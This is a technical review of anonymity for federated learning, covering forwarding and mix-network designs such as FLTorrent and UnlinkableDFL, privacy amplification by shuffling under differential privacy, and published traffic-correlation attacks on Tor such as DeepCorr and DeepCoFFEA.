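Clients never submit their own updates, because if they sometimes did, the client that submitted an update would also be the most likely to have produced it. A forwarder cannot read the update, and it cannot tell whether the previous client produced it or only passed it on. When $p=1/2$, half of all messages that reach a forwarder come straight from their source, so guessing that the previous client is the source will be right half the time. Raising $p$ makes this guess less reliable but increases traffic.

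Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues compare their method with homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add up encrypted updates without reading them. For a model with 900,000 parameters, they cite an encryption time of 3,111 seconds for the homomorphic method and estimate 0.29 seconds for theirs. Their extra keys, hashes and signatures add only 0.09% to a 6.87-megabyte message, but the repeated forwarding adds much more overhead.

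Clients need a reason to use their bandwidth to forward other clients' updates. The protocol rewards them with reputation, which makes it easier to get their own updates accepted, but it rewards only the first forwarder. If all forwarders shared the reward, each would do better to submit the update immediately than to pass it on and share the reward with another client. Every update would then pass through only one forwarder, which would know its source.

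The main weakness is collusion between the first forwarder and the server. The forwarder knows the source's pseudonym and the server can read the update, so together they can link the update to the pseudonym. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider this unlikely because clients know each other only by pseudonyms and people normally collude with those they know. But a server that runs some of the clients itself doesn't need to recruit a colluder. The paper's experiments, with 100 simulated clients over 500 rounds, tested whether reputations reflect good behaviour and did not measure anonymity.

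A related idea applies to some decentralised systems that have no server, where each client in turn trains a single model and passes it to a random neighbour. The neighbour may be able to see what the latest training changed. *Source Anonymity for Private Random Walk Decentralized Learning* (Egger, Lage and colleagues, 2025) has the client encrypt the model for a more distant client instead. Other clients, unable to read the model, pass it on at random until it reaches the recipient. The sender chooses the recipient at random, with probabilities that depend on distance, so that all clients other than the recipient's direct neighbours look equally likely to be the source.

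Egger and colleagues derive this result, with some approximations, for random networks in which every client has the same number of neighbours. They assume that the recipient knows only the network and the rule for choosing destinations. A recipient who also remembers when the model last passed by can rule out some sources. The method slows training, because with $N$ clients and $c$ neighbours each, the model needs roughly $N(c-1)/(c-2)$ steps to reach its destination. For 100 clients with four neighbours each, that is about 150 steps per training update, whereas an ordinary wandering model would be trained at every step.

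### Hiding the source in a BitTorrent swarm

Li and colleagues start from a different problem, which is how to distribute every update to every client quickly. Their system, FLTorrent, uses BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that cuts files into chunks and lets users download the chunks from one another. Each client publishes its update in chunks, collects everyone else's updates and computes the average itself. A coordinating machine, the tracker, decides which clients are neighbours.

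BitTorrent exposes the source of an update at the start of each round, when a client has only chunks of its own update to share. In tests without protection, neighbours could attribute chunks almost perfectly. As the round goes on, clients collect copies of other clients' chunks, so knowing who sent a chunk reveals less and less about who produced it.

FLTorrent therefore begins each round with a warm-up phase that spreads copies before normal sharing starts:

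- Each client sends a fifth of its chunks to randomly chosen clients outside its neighbourhood, over connections that it uses only once.
- Clients wait a random time of up to two seconds before they begin sending to neighbours.
- The tracker assigns each request, where possible, to a client that holds a copy, and turns to the source only if nobody else can help.

By default, the warm-up ends when every client holds at least 10% of all chunks in the round. Each client also limits how many of its own chunks it offers at a time, normally to one. If a client has one of its own chunks and $h$ others to choose from, and picks without regard to their source, the chance that it sends its own is $1/(1+h)$. With 50 clients and ten chunks each, the threshold is 50 chunks. At least 40 of those came from other clients, so the chance is at most 1/41, or about 2.4%.

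That limit applies to a single transfer, but an attacker can combine evidence from many. Li and colleagues therefore tested three attacks by clients that only observe what they receive. In a network of 100 clients with at least ten neighbours each, the most successful attack was right about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten neighbours. The number of neighbours had the largest effect, with the success rate falling from 27% for a minimum of five to 4.3% for a minimum of 25. When 25 clients colluded, the chance that at least one succeeded rose to 31%.

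The warm-up adds little time. With a 51-megabyte image model and typical home broadband speeds, it lasted 243 seconds but made the rest of the round faster, because chunks were already widely spread. The whole round took 1,965 seconds instead of 1,892, an increase of 3.9%. With files matching the sizes of four language models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the increase was between 6.6% and 10% on links of 7 to 10 gigabits per second. Those tests involved only file transfer, not training.

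These percentages are small partly because the underlying method is already slow. Every client has to download every update, so with 500 clients and the 51-megabyte model, each client downloads about 25 gigabytes per round. A round then takes nearly three hours.

FLTorrent does not protect against the global observer or the tracker, which knows which client produced each chunk. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume that the tracker does not collude with anyone. If the warm-up does not finish before the deadline, FLTorrent continues as ordinary BitTorrent and gives no guarantee for that round.

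### Clients as mixes

UnlinkableDFL, the system that Feng and colleagues developed, needs no tracker and is meant to withstand an observer who sees every link. It turns each client into a mix, so the same machines train the model and forward each other's packets. A round works as follows:

1. After training, a client cuts its update into fragments. Each fragment carries its position in the list of parameters but no sender's name. The client stores each number in 8 bits instead of 32 and compresses the result.
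2. It puts the fragments into Sphinx packets of equal size and chooses a separate random route for each one. In the default setting a route has at most two hops.
3. It places the packets in an outbox together with packets that it is relaying for others. If there are fewer than 100, it adds cover packets to make up the number. It shuffles the outbox and releases each packet after a random delay, with a mean of 0.1 seconds.
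4. Each relay passes the packet through its own outbox in the same way.
5. The recipient discards cover packets and acknowledges real fragments through single-use reply blocks. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender tries again by a new route.
6. Each client averages the fragments it has for each part of the model. Where it has received none, it keeps its own values.

Feng and colleagues tested the design with 32 clients, each connected to four neighbours. The clients trained LeNet-5, a small neural network, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The simulated attacker saw the time, size and direction of every packet on every link, and combined three clues to identify the sender of a given fragment: which client delivered it, which had been sending at a matching time, and which had been sending an unusually large amount.

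| Configuration | Correct sender named | Chance level | Processor time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixnet | 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.6 s |
| One hop | 1.00 | 0.25 | 9.5 s |
| Two hops, no cover packets | 0.10 | 0.08 | 9.7 s |
| Two hops, no random delays | 0.06 | 0.08 | 296.7 s |
| Full design | 0.08 | 0.08 | 14.2 s |

The full design reduced the attacker to guessing which client had sent a given fragment. With two hops, only 12 of the 32 clients were close enough to have sent it, and with one hop, only the four neighbours were. More connections would enlarge the anonymity set, but each client would have to maintain more links.

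This also explains why one of the privacy figures in the paper looks more impressive than it is. Feng and colleagues calculate a "path entropy" of 13.3 bits for the default setting. It counts $100+100^2=10{,}100$ possible ways through the shuffled outboxes, and $\log_2 10{,}100\approx13.3$. But many of these paths start at the same client. The uncertainty about the sender can be at most $\log_2 12\approx3.6$ bits. Their formal bound takes this into account:

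$$p_{\text{link}}\le\gamma\cdot2^{-H},$$

where $p_{\text{link}}$ is the attacker's best chance of naming the sender, $H$ is the min-entropy of the paths (which depends only on the likeliest one), and $\gamma$ is the largest number of paths that lead back to any one client. If all 10,100 paths are equally likely and divide evenly among 12 clients, $\gamma$ is about 842 and the bound is 842/10,100, or one in twelve.

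The second hop provided nearly all the measured protection. Without cover packets the attacker did only slightly better than chance, and without random delays it did no better than chance. The delays limited traffic, because without them clients kept refilling their outboxes with cover packets and flooded the network. Cover traffic and delays may still be needed for protection, because a better attack might make more use of timing and volume. Feng and colleagues devised the attack themselves, since no existing one suited a network of this kind. They describe their bound as a guide to choosing settings, because it assumes that timing reveals nothing about the sender. The attacker's success rose from 0.06 to 0.11 as the share of dishonest relays rose from zero to a quarter. The test did not cover attackers who delay or drop packets, or recipients who recognise a sender from the content of the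 fragments.

Mixing lengthened each round from 6.3 to 40.5 seconds and raised the data each client sent from about 12 to 60 MB. Processor time only doubled, so most of the added time was waiting. The round trip for a fragment and its acknowledgement took 29.7 seconds with routes of up to two hops and 245 seconds with routes of up to five. The longer routes did not measurably improve privacy against this attacker.

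The model learned about equally well with the mixnet on or off. With 100 clients, it was less accurate than Fedstellar, an existing platform without anonymity, on MNIST (73% against 88%), but more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (39% against 34%). These gaps must come from parts of the system other than the mixnet.

### Why model updates are awkward traffic

A chat message fits into one or a few packets, but the 51-megabyte model from Li and colleagues' tests would fill about 5,300 packets of the size UnlinkableDFL uses. If the network lost one packet in a thousand, all 5,300 would arrive only about once in 200 attempts. A system for model updates therefore has to resend missing packets or average incomplete updates, and UnlinkableDFL does both.

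Large updates also require a lot of cover traffic. Suppose a client uploads one such update a day through a network like Loopix, in which at most a third of a client's packets are real. To finish in ten minutes, it has to send about 160 MB. To keep the upload from standing out, it must send at the same rate all day, or about 23 GB in total. It could instead spread the 160 MB over the whole day, but then the model would improve only once a day. Some such trade-off is unavoidable, since in theory strong anonymity always requires more delay, more bandwidth or both.

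The added delay and traffic recur in every training round. At the rates measured for UnlinkableDFL, 1,000 rounds would take nine and a half hours longer than without the mixnet, and each client would send an extra 48 gigabytes. An observer can also watch many of the same clients again in every round.

Federated learning usually runs in synchronised rounds. Clients that upload at the same time can hide among one another, as in Chaum's batches, but their packets also reach the relays all at once, and the round has to wait for slow packets or go on without them. TorMentor avoids the waiting by letting clients send whenever they are ready, but fewer may then be sending at any given moment, leaving each with fewer others to hide among.

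It is hard to predict from the existing tests how these systems would handle a large model. Feng and colleagues ran all their clients on one server with 50 processor cores, so packets never crossed home or intercontinental connections. Their compressed LeNet-5 update filled only seven packets, about 70 kilobytes. Much of the 60 MB each client sent was padding, which depends more on the outbox size and round length than on the model. In one test, sending only a tenth of the fragments lowered accuracy by two percentage points but did not directly reduce the packet rate, because cover packets replaced the missing fragments.

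We therefore can't assume that traffic would also increase fivefold for a bigger model. Real fragments would replace some of the padding, but each would have to cross several clients' connections. Feng and colleagues report that two larger image models, SqueezeNet and MobileNetV2, could generate hundreds of megabytes or more per round in large networks. Both are still much smaller than current language models.

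FLTorrent's transfer tests reached 70 billion parameters, but Li and colleagues measured attribution only with the 51-megabyte model. Neither project tested whether an attacker could identify senders while a large model was training. Fung's clients communicated across continents, but their updates were the smallest of all.

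## How much privacy does an anonymous channel add, in theory?

Feng and colleagues reduced their simulated attacker to guessing, but this shows only that one particular attack failed, and a better one might still succeed. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what any attacker can learn. Since 2018, researchers have been able to calculate how much an anonymous channel strengthens that limit. The gain is large when thousands of clients each send one short, noisy report. Model updates are a harder case because they are long and clients send them repeatedly.

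### Local and central differential privacy

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that differ only in what one client holds. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Under differential privacy, whatever the attacker sees would have been nearly as likely if any one client had held different data. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a hospital did or did not treat a certain patient. With $\varepsilon=1$, what the attacker sees can change those odds by a factor of at most $e\approx2.72$, which would raise the probability from 50% to 73%. The second parameter, $\delta$, allows for rare failures of this limit and should be smaller than one divided by the number of clients.

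In the central version, clients trust the server with their data, and the server adds noise to the result. In the local version, each client adds noise before sending anything. The local guarantee, with parameter $\varepsilon_0$, holds even if everyone else colludes, because the noise is already in the message.

The simplest local method, randomised response, dates from the 1960s. A client with a yes-or-no answer gives the true one with probability $e^{\varepsilon_0}/(e^{\varepsilon_0}+1)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon_0=1$, and the false one otherwise. The server can correct the total because the rate of false answers is known, but with 10,000 clients the corrected count will typically be off by about 96. A trusted server could achieve $\varepsilon=1$ by adding noise of about 1.4 to the true count. The gap widens with more clients, since the local error grows with the square root of their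 number and the trusted server's noise stays the same.

### Encode, Shuffle, Analyze

Google ran into this problem with RAPPOR, a system that collects statistics from the Chrome browser with local differential privacy. After three years of running it, Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *PROCHLO*, reported that an analysis of a billion reports could miss a signal common to a million of them. They proposed placing an intermediary between the clients and the analysis, in a design called Encode, Shuffle, Analyze:

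1. The client's software removes unnecessary detail from the data, may split the data into fragments or add noise, and encrypts the result in two layers.
2. The shuffler removes the outer layer and discards the sender's address and the time of arrival. It waits until it has a large batch, for instance a day's worth, drops any category of report that too few clients have sent, and forwards the rest in random order.
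3. The analyser removes the inner layer and computes the statistics.

The shuffler resembles the relay in Oblivious HTTP, but it also holds and reorders reports, as a mix does. If it colludes with the analyser, the two can link every report to its sender, and the client's only remaining protection is the noise it added.

Prochlo, the working version, runs the shuffler in an Intel SGX enclave, as MixNN does with its proxy. One company can therefore run both the shuffler and the analysis without asking clients to trust it. A batch is too large to fit in the enclave, so most of it stays outside, encrypted. Prochlo fetches and re-encrypts this data in a pattern designed to reveal almost nothing about the final order.

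Bittau and colleagues did not calculate how much the shuffling improved the privacy guarantee. A year later, Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, did. They proved that if each of $n$ clients adds noise with a local parameter $\varepsilon_0$ below 1, the shuffled batch satisfies central differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of the order of

$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

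The server adds no noise of its own. Cheu and colleagues independently proved a similar result for randomised response and formally defined this arrangement, now called the shuffle model.

### Hiding among clones

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) gives the easiest proof to follow. Suppose the attacker knows every client's data except hospital A's, which must be either $x$ or $x'$. Local differential privacy ensures that no message is more than $e^{\varepsilon_0}$ times as likely to come from one client as from another. Each of the other clients therefore has a probability $e^{-\varepsilon_0}$ of sending a message exactly as if it held $x$ or $x'$, with either equally likely. Feldman and colleagues call such a message a clone.

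With $\varepsilon_0=1$, the probability of a clone is 37%, so about 3,700 of 10,000 clients are clones, roughly half copying $x$ and half copying $x'$. The split varies at random by about 30 in either direction. Hospital A's message makes one of the two groups larger by one. Even an attacker who could see both group sizes would have to detect that difference of one against a random variation of about 30.

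That variation grows with the square root of the number of clients, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many clients. Weaker local noise produces fewer clones and makes A's message reveal more to begin with. At $\varepsilon_0=3$, only 5% of the other messages are clones.

The first general bound was far too loose when clients added little noise. For $\varepsilon_0$ above 1, it grew like $e^{3\varepsilon_0}/\sqrt n$. In 2019 Balle, Bell and colleagues reduced this to $e^{\varepsilon_0}/\sqrt n$ with an argument they called the privacy blanket, which isolates the part of each message's randomness that is the same for all clients. In randomised response with $\varepsilon_0=1$, for example, a client in effect tosses a fair coin 54% of the time and answers truthfully otherwise. The coin tosses don't depend on anyone's data, so together they form a blanket that hides the true answers.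 Feldman and colleagues then improved the bound to $e^{\varepsilon_0/2}/\sqrt n$, which is the best possible rate. At $\varepsilon_0=3$, the numerators of the three bounds are about 8,100, 20 and 4.5.

### A worked example

Feldman and colleagues' theorem covers $n$ shuffled messages with local parameter $\varepsilon_0$. The batch is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with

$$\varepsilon\le\log(1+rs),\qquad r=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_0}+1},\qquad s=8\sqrt{\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}\log(4/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{8e^{\varepsilon_0}}{n},$$

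provided that $n\ge16\,e^{\varepsilon_0}\log(2/\delta)$.

All logarithms are natural. Take $\varepsilon_0=1$, $\delta=10^{-6}$ and 10,000 honest reports. Then $\log(4/\delta)$ is about 15.2, and $s$ comes to

$$\frac{8\sqrt{2.718\cdot15.2}}{100}+\frac{8\cdot2.718}{10{,}000}\approx0.516 .$$

The other factor, $r$, is 0.462, so $\varepsilon\le\log(1+0.462\cdot0.516)\approx0.21$. The condition holds, because $16\log(2/\delta)$ is about 232, and $e$ times that is about 631, well below 10,000. Leaving aside the small chance of failure, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 55%, instead of 73%.

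The same formula gives these values for other crowds and for weaker noise:

| Honest reports | $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon_0=1$ | $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon_0=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Condition fails | Condition fails |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | Condition fails |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

With 100 reports, the condition fails for any positive $\varepsilon_0$, so the formula gives the client only its local guarantee. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) includes this case in its version of the theorem by setting $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0$ outside the valid range. Feldman and colleagues also provide a numerical method that does not require the condition. For 100 reports, it can still bring $\varepsilon$ somewhat below 1, but the privacy gain is much smaller than with thousands of reports.

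Later work has tightened the bounds without changing the overall conclusion. *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) proves that the privacy blanket gives the best bound of any method that splits messages into shared and individual parts, and provides a fast way to compute it. In all the paper's tests, $\varepsilon$ was at least 10% lower than under earlier bounds, and it was up to 50% lower for weak noise and small crowds. The upper bounds also came close to the computed lower bounds, so better proofs could reduce $\varepsilon$ only a little further.

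Su and colleagues also warn about an improved clone theorem that Feldman and colleagues published in 2023. Its proof contained an error, and the version corrected that October holds only for some kinds of noise. By then the error had begun to spread, and Su and colleagues list four later papers that rely on it. The general theorem quoted in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy* appears to be the 2023 one. Using it would lower the 0.21 in the example to 0.18, but the older, weaker bound is safer unless the correction covers the kind of noise used.

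### Without noise there is nothing to amplify

Shuffling offers no differential privacy by itself, as Erlingsson and colleagues state in the 2018 paper. Suppose hospital A would send the update 3.1 if it had treated a certain patient and 3.2 if it had not, and no other hospital's update has either value. The probability that an attacker finds 3.1 in the shuffled batch is then 1 if the hospital treated the patient and 0 if it did not, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition unless $\delta$ is 1. The same is true of a perfect mix network and of MixNN, which forwards the exact values of every layer, though MixNN may still defeat many attacks in practice.

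Noise also limits how well an attacker can match messages to clients, which is closer to what anonymous routing is for. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, considered an attacker who knows every client's data and wants to find one client's message in the batch. They proved that the attacker succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}}{n},$$

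compared with $1/n$ for a random guess. With $\varepsilon_0=1$ and 10,000 clients, that is 0.027%. With eight hospitals it is 34%, against 12.5% for guessing, and at $\varepsilon_0=3$ the formula gives a value above 1, which is no limit at all. If nobody adds noise, a client whose message is unlike all the others is certain to be found. Their example is an election in which only one voter could have chosen candidate A or B, so anyone can pick out that voter's ballot however well the officials shuffle.

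Another kind of randomness can replace noise if the server needs only a sum. *How to Securely Shuffle?* (Damie, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 2006 protocol by Ishai and colleagues. Each client splits its value into random shares that add up to it and sends each share as a separate message. For example, if only the last two digits of any total are kept, a client can send 5 as 62, 81 and 62, which add up to 205. Once the shares of many clients are mixed, working out which ones belong together is computationally infeasible, but the sum of all the shares is still exact.

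The result is a form of secure aggregation, but every client has to send several messages instead of one. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, point out that the shuffler must then also hide which messages came from the same client, for example by concealing when they arrived.

### From short reports to model updates

Shuffling itself does not reduce accuracy in federated learning, because the order of the updates does not affect their average. In a typical round, each client trains on its own data, scales its update down if it exceeds a fixed size, adds noise and sends the result through the shuffler. The record count sent with the update needs the same protection, since it can also reveal the sender.

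Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Shuffled Model of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, combined shuffling with compressed updates and with random sampling of clients and records. Sampling brings a gain of its own. By the standard formula, which Feldman and colleagues also quote, using a random 1% of the clients turns $\varepsilon=0.21$ into

$$\log\!\big(1+0.01\,(e^{0.21}-1)\big)\approx0.002 .$$

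But this second gain exists only against an attacker who does not know which clients were sampled. In federated averaging the server picks the clients, so the gain does not apply to a curious server unless someone else samples them in secret.

The length of an update is a serious obstacle. The noise has to hide every parameter at once, so a client must divide its fixed $\varepsilon_0$ among them. With $\varepsilon_0=1$ and the 900,000 parameters of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' example, an equal split leaves about a millionth for each. If the client used randomised response to report whether each parameter should go up or down, each answer would be right with probability 0.5000003. *RAIN* (2026), which develops secure aggregation for the shuffle model, notes that strict local privacy often requires enough noise to significantly harm the model.

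*FLAME* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem for federated learning by having each client send only some of its parameters. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2020) tested the same approach on other data in *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited*. When a client had several items to report, choosing one at random and spending the whole privacy budget on it always gave a better trade-off than dividing the budget among them all. They also recommend sending different parts of a report as separate, unlinkable messages, which for a large model would mean a great many messages per client.

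Clients can also add less local noise and rely on the crowd to make up for it. The 2020 paper reached good accuracy with strong central guarantees this way, including for neural networks trained on standard image sets. In its example with smartphone locations, the central parameter was 0.5 and the local one about 12. At $\varepsilon_0=12$, one message can change an attacker's odds by a factor of about 163,000. In another example, with a central parameter of 1, a client flipped each bit of its report with probability 2.3 in a million. Anyone who could link these reports to their senders would see the senders' data almost unaltered. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that such settings require "great trust in how reports are anonymized".

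I think this weakens the usual argument for the shuffle model, that clients don't have to trust anyone with their data. If the shuffler is dishonest, a client still has a meaningful privacy guarantee at $\varepsilon_0=1$ but almost none at $\varepsilon_0=12$.

The type of noise matters as well. Training systems commonly use Gaussian noise, which has no finite $\varepsilon_0$ of the kind that most of the theorems assume. General bounds that allow for it tend to show little amplification in moderately large crowds. Takagi and Liew avoid $\varepsilon_0$ altogether. They describe each kind of noise by a single number, $\chi$, and show that in very large crowds $\varepsilon$ is roughly

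$$\frac1\chi\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}} .$$

This gives Gaussian noise a proper place in the theory, and they provide a numerical method for crowds of ordinary size.

### Many rounds

A client that takes part in many rounds loses some privacy in each. In the worked example, five rounds at $\varepsilon=0.21$ add up to about 1.07, slightly more than a single report reveals without any shuffling. For longer runs there is a better rule than simple addition. In the form that the 2020 paper uses, $k$ rounds with parameter $\varepsilon$ have a total of

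$$\frac{k\varepsilon^2}{2}+\sqrt k\,\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k\pi/2}\;\varepsilon}{\delta'}\right)},$$

where $\delta'$ is a small extra chance of failure. With $\delta'=10^{-6}$, 100 rounds come to about 14, which is no useful protection.

To keep the total privacy loss ($\varepsilon$) at 1 across 1,000 rounds, each round can use only about 0.006. With $\varepsilon_0=1$, Feldman and colleagues' formula then requires about 15 million reports in every round. Even with that many reports, the chances of failure add up to about 0.001 across all rounds, far above one divided by the number of clients.

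These figures are pessimistic because neither formula is tight. A related measure, Rényi differential privacy, gives a more precise total over many rounds. For $\varepsilon_0$ above 1, the first shuffling bound in this measure grew like $e^{6\varepsilon_0}$. Girgis and colleagues reduced that to $e^{2\varepsilon_0}$, and Feldman and colleagues' numerical method gives a still tighter bound. These refinements lower the total, but it still rises with the number of rounds.

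The calculation also assumes that the server cannot link a client's updates from one round to the next. If the watch in the sleep study sends 60 updates as "client 4417", the server can treat them as one long message. Even if each update has $\varepsilon_0=1$, the local parameter of the whole series can be as high as 60, and no crowd is large enough to provide useful privacy amplification at that level. An anonymous channel that hides names but keeps pseudonyms therefore loses most of the benefit.

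### Perfect shufflers and real ones

The proofs assume a shuffler that puts messages into a completely random order, loses none of them and reveals nothing about how it arranged them. Damie and colleagues compared 26 protocols that could do this and found that research on differential privacy mostly treats the shuffler as a black box. They cite an earlier observation that only the Prochlo paper had described its shuffler in detail. They also criticise several papers for giving mix networks as an example of a secure shuffler without mentioning known attacks that identify or censor senders.

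The protocols differ in whom clients have to trust and in what can go wrong:

| Type of shuffler | Trust needed | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mix networks | One honest relay on each message's route | Traffic analysis in many designs; relays can usually drop messages |
| Verifiable shufflers, whose servers prove that they shuffled correctly | One honest server in the classic designs | Clients must also trust the initial setup |
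| DC networks, in which random masks cancel out when combined | One honest server out of two in Spectrum, a recent design | Each server's work grows with the square of the number of messages |
| Multi-party computation, in which servers shuffle data that none of them can read | From one honest server to more than three quarters of them | Practical only with a handful of servers |
| Trusted hardware, such as Prochlo | The chip's manufacturer | Patterns of memory use can leak the order |

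Mix networks have among the lowest overhead of these designs, but they fit the assumptions of the proofs least well. A relay that drops messages makes the crowd smaller, and almost none of the designs in the survey would prevent this. Damie and colleagues also consider Tor as a ready-made shuffler. It is easy to set up, since the operator only needs a web server that clients can reach through Tor, but they warn that it is especially vulnerable to attacks that identify senders. Tor also keeps messages roughly in the order clients sent them, whereas the theorem requires a random order.

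All but one of the surveyed protocols let an observer see how many messages each client sends and how large they are. This matters little if every client sends one message of the same size, as in the theorem, but it can matter if clients send different numbers of fragments.

Small crowds are a further problem for the systems built for federated learning so far. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, Feldman and colleagues' formula gives no gain for crowds of 232 or fewer, however much noise the clients add. In UnlinkableDFL's main test, an update could be hidden among 12 clients, and Li and colleagues measured attribution in a network of 100. Clients in such small groups would have to rely mainly on their own noise. Only clients that really add their noise count toward the theorem's $n$, so fake or colluding ones contribute nothing.

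The 2020 paper by Erlingsson and colleagues states its assumptions unusually clearly. It models a shuffler as either fully trustworthy or fully compromised. An attacker may watch the network, and clients may have to send dummy reports so that the attacker learns nothing from where their messages go. The model leaves out most of what the timing and volume of that traffic might reveal, so the calculated $\varepsilon$ holds only if timing and volume reveal nothing.

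## What can an observer learn by watching the traffic?

An internet provider can record the timing, size and direction of encrypted packets without running a relay or taking part in the training. If it sees the traffic entering and leaving an anonymity network, those records may be enough to work out which client sent which update.

### Matching the two ends of a connection

When relays forward packets as fast as they can, the pattern of packets leaving the network resembles the pattern that entered it. Shmatikov and Wang measured this resemblance in *Timing Analysis in Low-Latency Mix Networks* (2006). They simulated 3,000 web connections through chains of mixes that added no deliberate delay, and assumed an attacker who watches the first and last links for 60 seconds and counts the packets in each second. Counts from the two ends of the same connection had a correlation of nearly 0.9, compared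 with less than 0.3 for unrelated connections. With the best correlation threshold, the attacker wrongly rejected 0.4% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 0.4% of non-matching ones, whereas guessing would give 50% for both.

Shmatikov and Wang then tried several defences, each adding about one dummy packet for every real one. Sending dummies at a constant rate while forwarding real packets immediately raised the error only to 0.5%, because the bursts of real packets still stood out. Their own method, adaptive padding, has the mixes insert dummies into unusually long gaps. It raised the error to 44.7% without delaying any real packets. But the destination has to recognise and discard the dummies, so the method does not protect against a malicious server, which is a serious limitation when the client wants to hide from the server.

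Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2015), in *RAPTOR*, moved from simulation to the live Tor network and asked what large internet providers could see. Data and acknowledgements often take different routes across the internet. Sun and colleagues found that an observer needs to see only one of the two at each end, which makes many more providers potential attackers. In their test, 50 clients each downloaded a 100-megabyte file through Tor from one of 50 servers. After five minutes of traffic, they had matched 95% of the clients to the right server. They found no match for the rest and made no false matches. Routes also change, and over one month these changes increased the number of Tor connections exposed at both ends by up to 50%. (Other attacks in the same paper divert traffic, which takes more than watching.)

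*Towards an Autonomous System Monitor for Mitigating Correlation Attacks* (2016) calls the statistical results questionable because fifty connections are a small sample. Sun and colleagues' confidence interval allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.15%, which would produce about 37 false matches per client among 25,000 connections.

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018), in *DeepCorr*, needed far less traffic. They trained a neural network to recognise how Tor distorts packet timings and sizes, using visits to about 50,000 popular websites, half for training and half for testing. From the first 300 packets of each connection, it found about 80% of the true pairs while wrongly accepting 0.1% of the false ones. Older methods found less than 5% at the same false-positive rate. With 450 packets, DeepCorr's figure rose to 95%. In a separate comparison, with about 900 kilobytes per connection,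 DeepCorr was 96% accurate and RAPTOR's method 4%. The training goes out of date, however, and results began to slip after about three weeks and were much worse after three months.

*DeepCoFFEA* (Oh, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reduced false matches by repeating the comparison. It divided 25 seconds of traffic into 11 overlapping windows and accepted a pair only if at least nine windows matched. Comparing a single window found 97–98% of the true pairs but wrongly accepted 12% of the false ones. Requiring nine matches reduced the false-positive rate to 0.13% and missed hardly any more true pairs. On 10,000 test connections, with the false-positive rate set to 0.01%, the method found 85% of the true pairs, compared with 7.6% for DeepCorr. The computation took 25 minutes instead of five and a half days, and the method worked equally well on traffic recorded 14 months before its training data.

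Oh and colleagues still found between 84% and 95% of the true pairs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, when clients used existing defences such as padding. Their own padding scheme, designed to disrupt the windows, worked better but added about 50% more traffic. *MUFFLER* (Seo, You and colleagues, 2025) proposes shuffling and splitting connections instead.

### Few true pairs among many candidates

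A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly wrong answers, because there are so many false pairs to reject. If $N$ connections enter the network and the same $N$ leave it, each client has one true partner and $N-1$ false ones. If the attacker finds a share $t$ of the true pairs and wrongly accepts a share $\rho$ of the false ones, the proportion of accepted pairs that are correct is

$$\frac{t}{t+\rho\,(N-1)} .$$

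In DeepCorr's test, with 25,000 connections, $0.8/(0.8+25)$, or about 3%, of the flagged matches would be correct. For each client, the attacker would get 25 wrong suspects and usually the right one as well. Oh et al. also raise this objection to earlier attacks.

The next table shows the formula's results for three of the tests. The last column is for a group of 100, assuming the same error rates.

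| Attack | Connections tested | True pairs found | False pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that are correct | With 100 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatikov and Wang, no defence | 3,000 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 8% | 72% |
| DeepCorr, 300 packets | 25,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 3% | 89% |
| DeepCoFFEA | 10,000 | 85% | 0.01% | 46% | 99% |

These laboratory tests also assume that an attacker who sees a connection enter the network will see it leave. In practice, most connections leave somewhere the attacker is not watching. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated the real proportions by simulating Tor as it was in May 2026. In ten minutes, an attacker with about 1% of Tor's bandwidth would see 13,889 connections on the client side and 36,300 on the far side. Of the 504 million possible pairs, only 352 would be two ends of the same connection. Even an attacker who found all 352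 would need a false-positive rate below one in 1.4 million for more than half of the reported matches to be correct.

Hong and colleagues tested their faster version of DeepCoFFEA under these conditions. They measured its precision (the proportion of accepted pairs that are correct), averaged over all possible detection rates. This average fell from 0.96 in the laboratory setting to 0.53 with realistic proportions, while DeepCoFFEA's fell from 0.94 to 0.42. They conclude that the main obstacle to large-scale attacks is now the scarcity of true pairs rather than computing power.

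Some passive observers are better placed to see both ends of a connection than that attacker, who runs relays. In the same simulation, an observer at the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, where many providers hand traffic to one another, would see both ends of 12.9% of all Tor connections. An observer at the best-placed single network would see both ends of 2.9%. At the highest traffic level simulated, the observer at the exchange would also have recorded the other end of about 64% of the client connections it saw, compared with 2.5% for the attacker with relays. Hong and colleagues did not measure how accurately such observers could match the connections.

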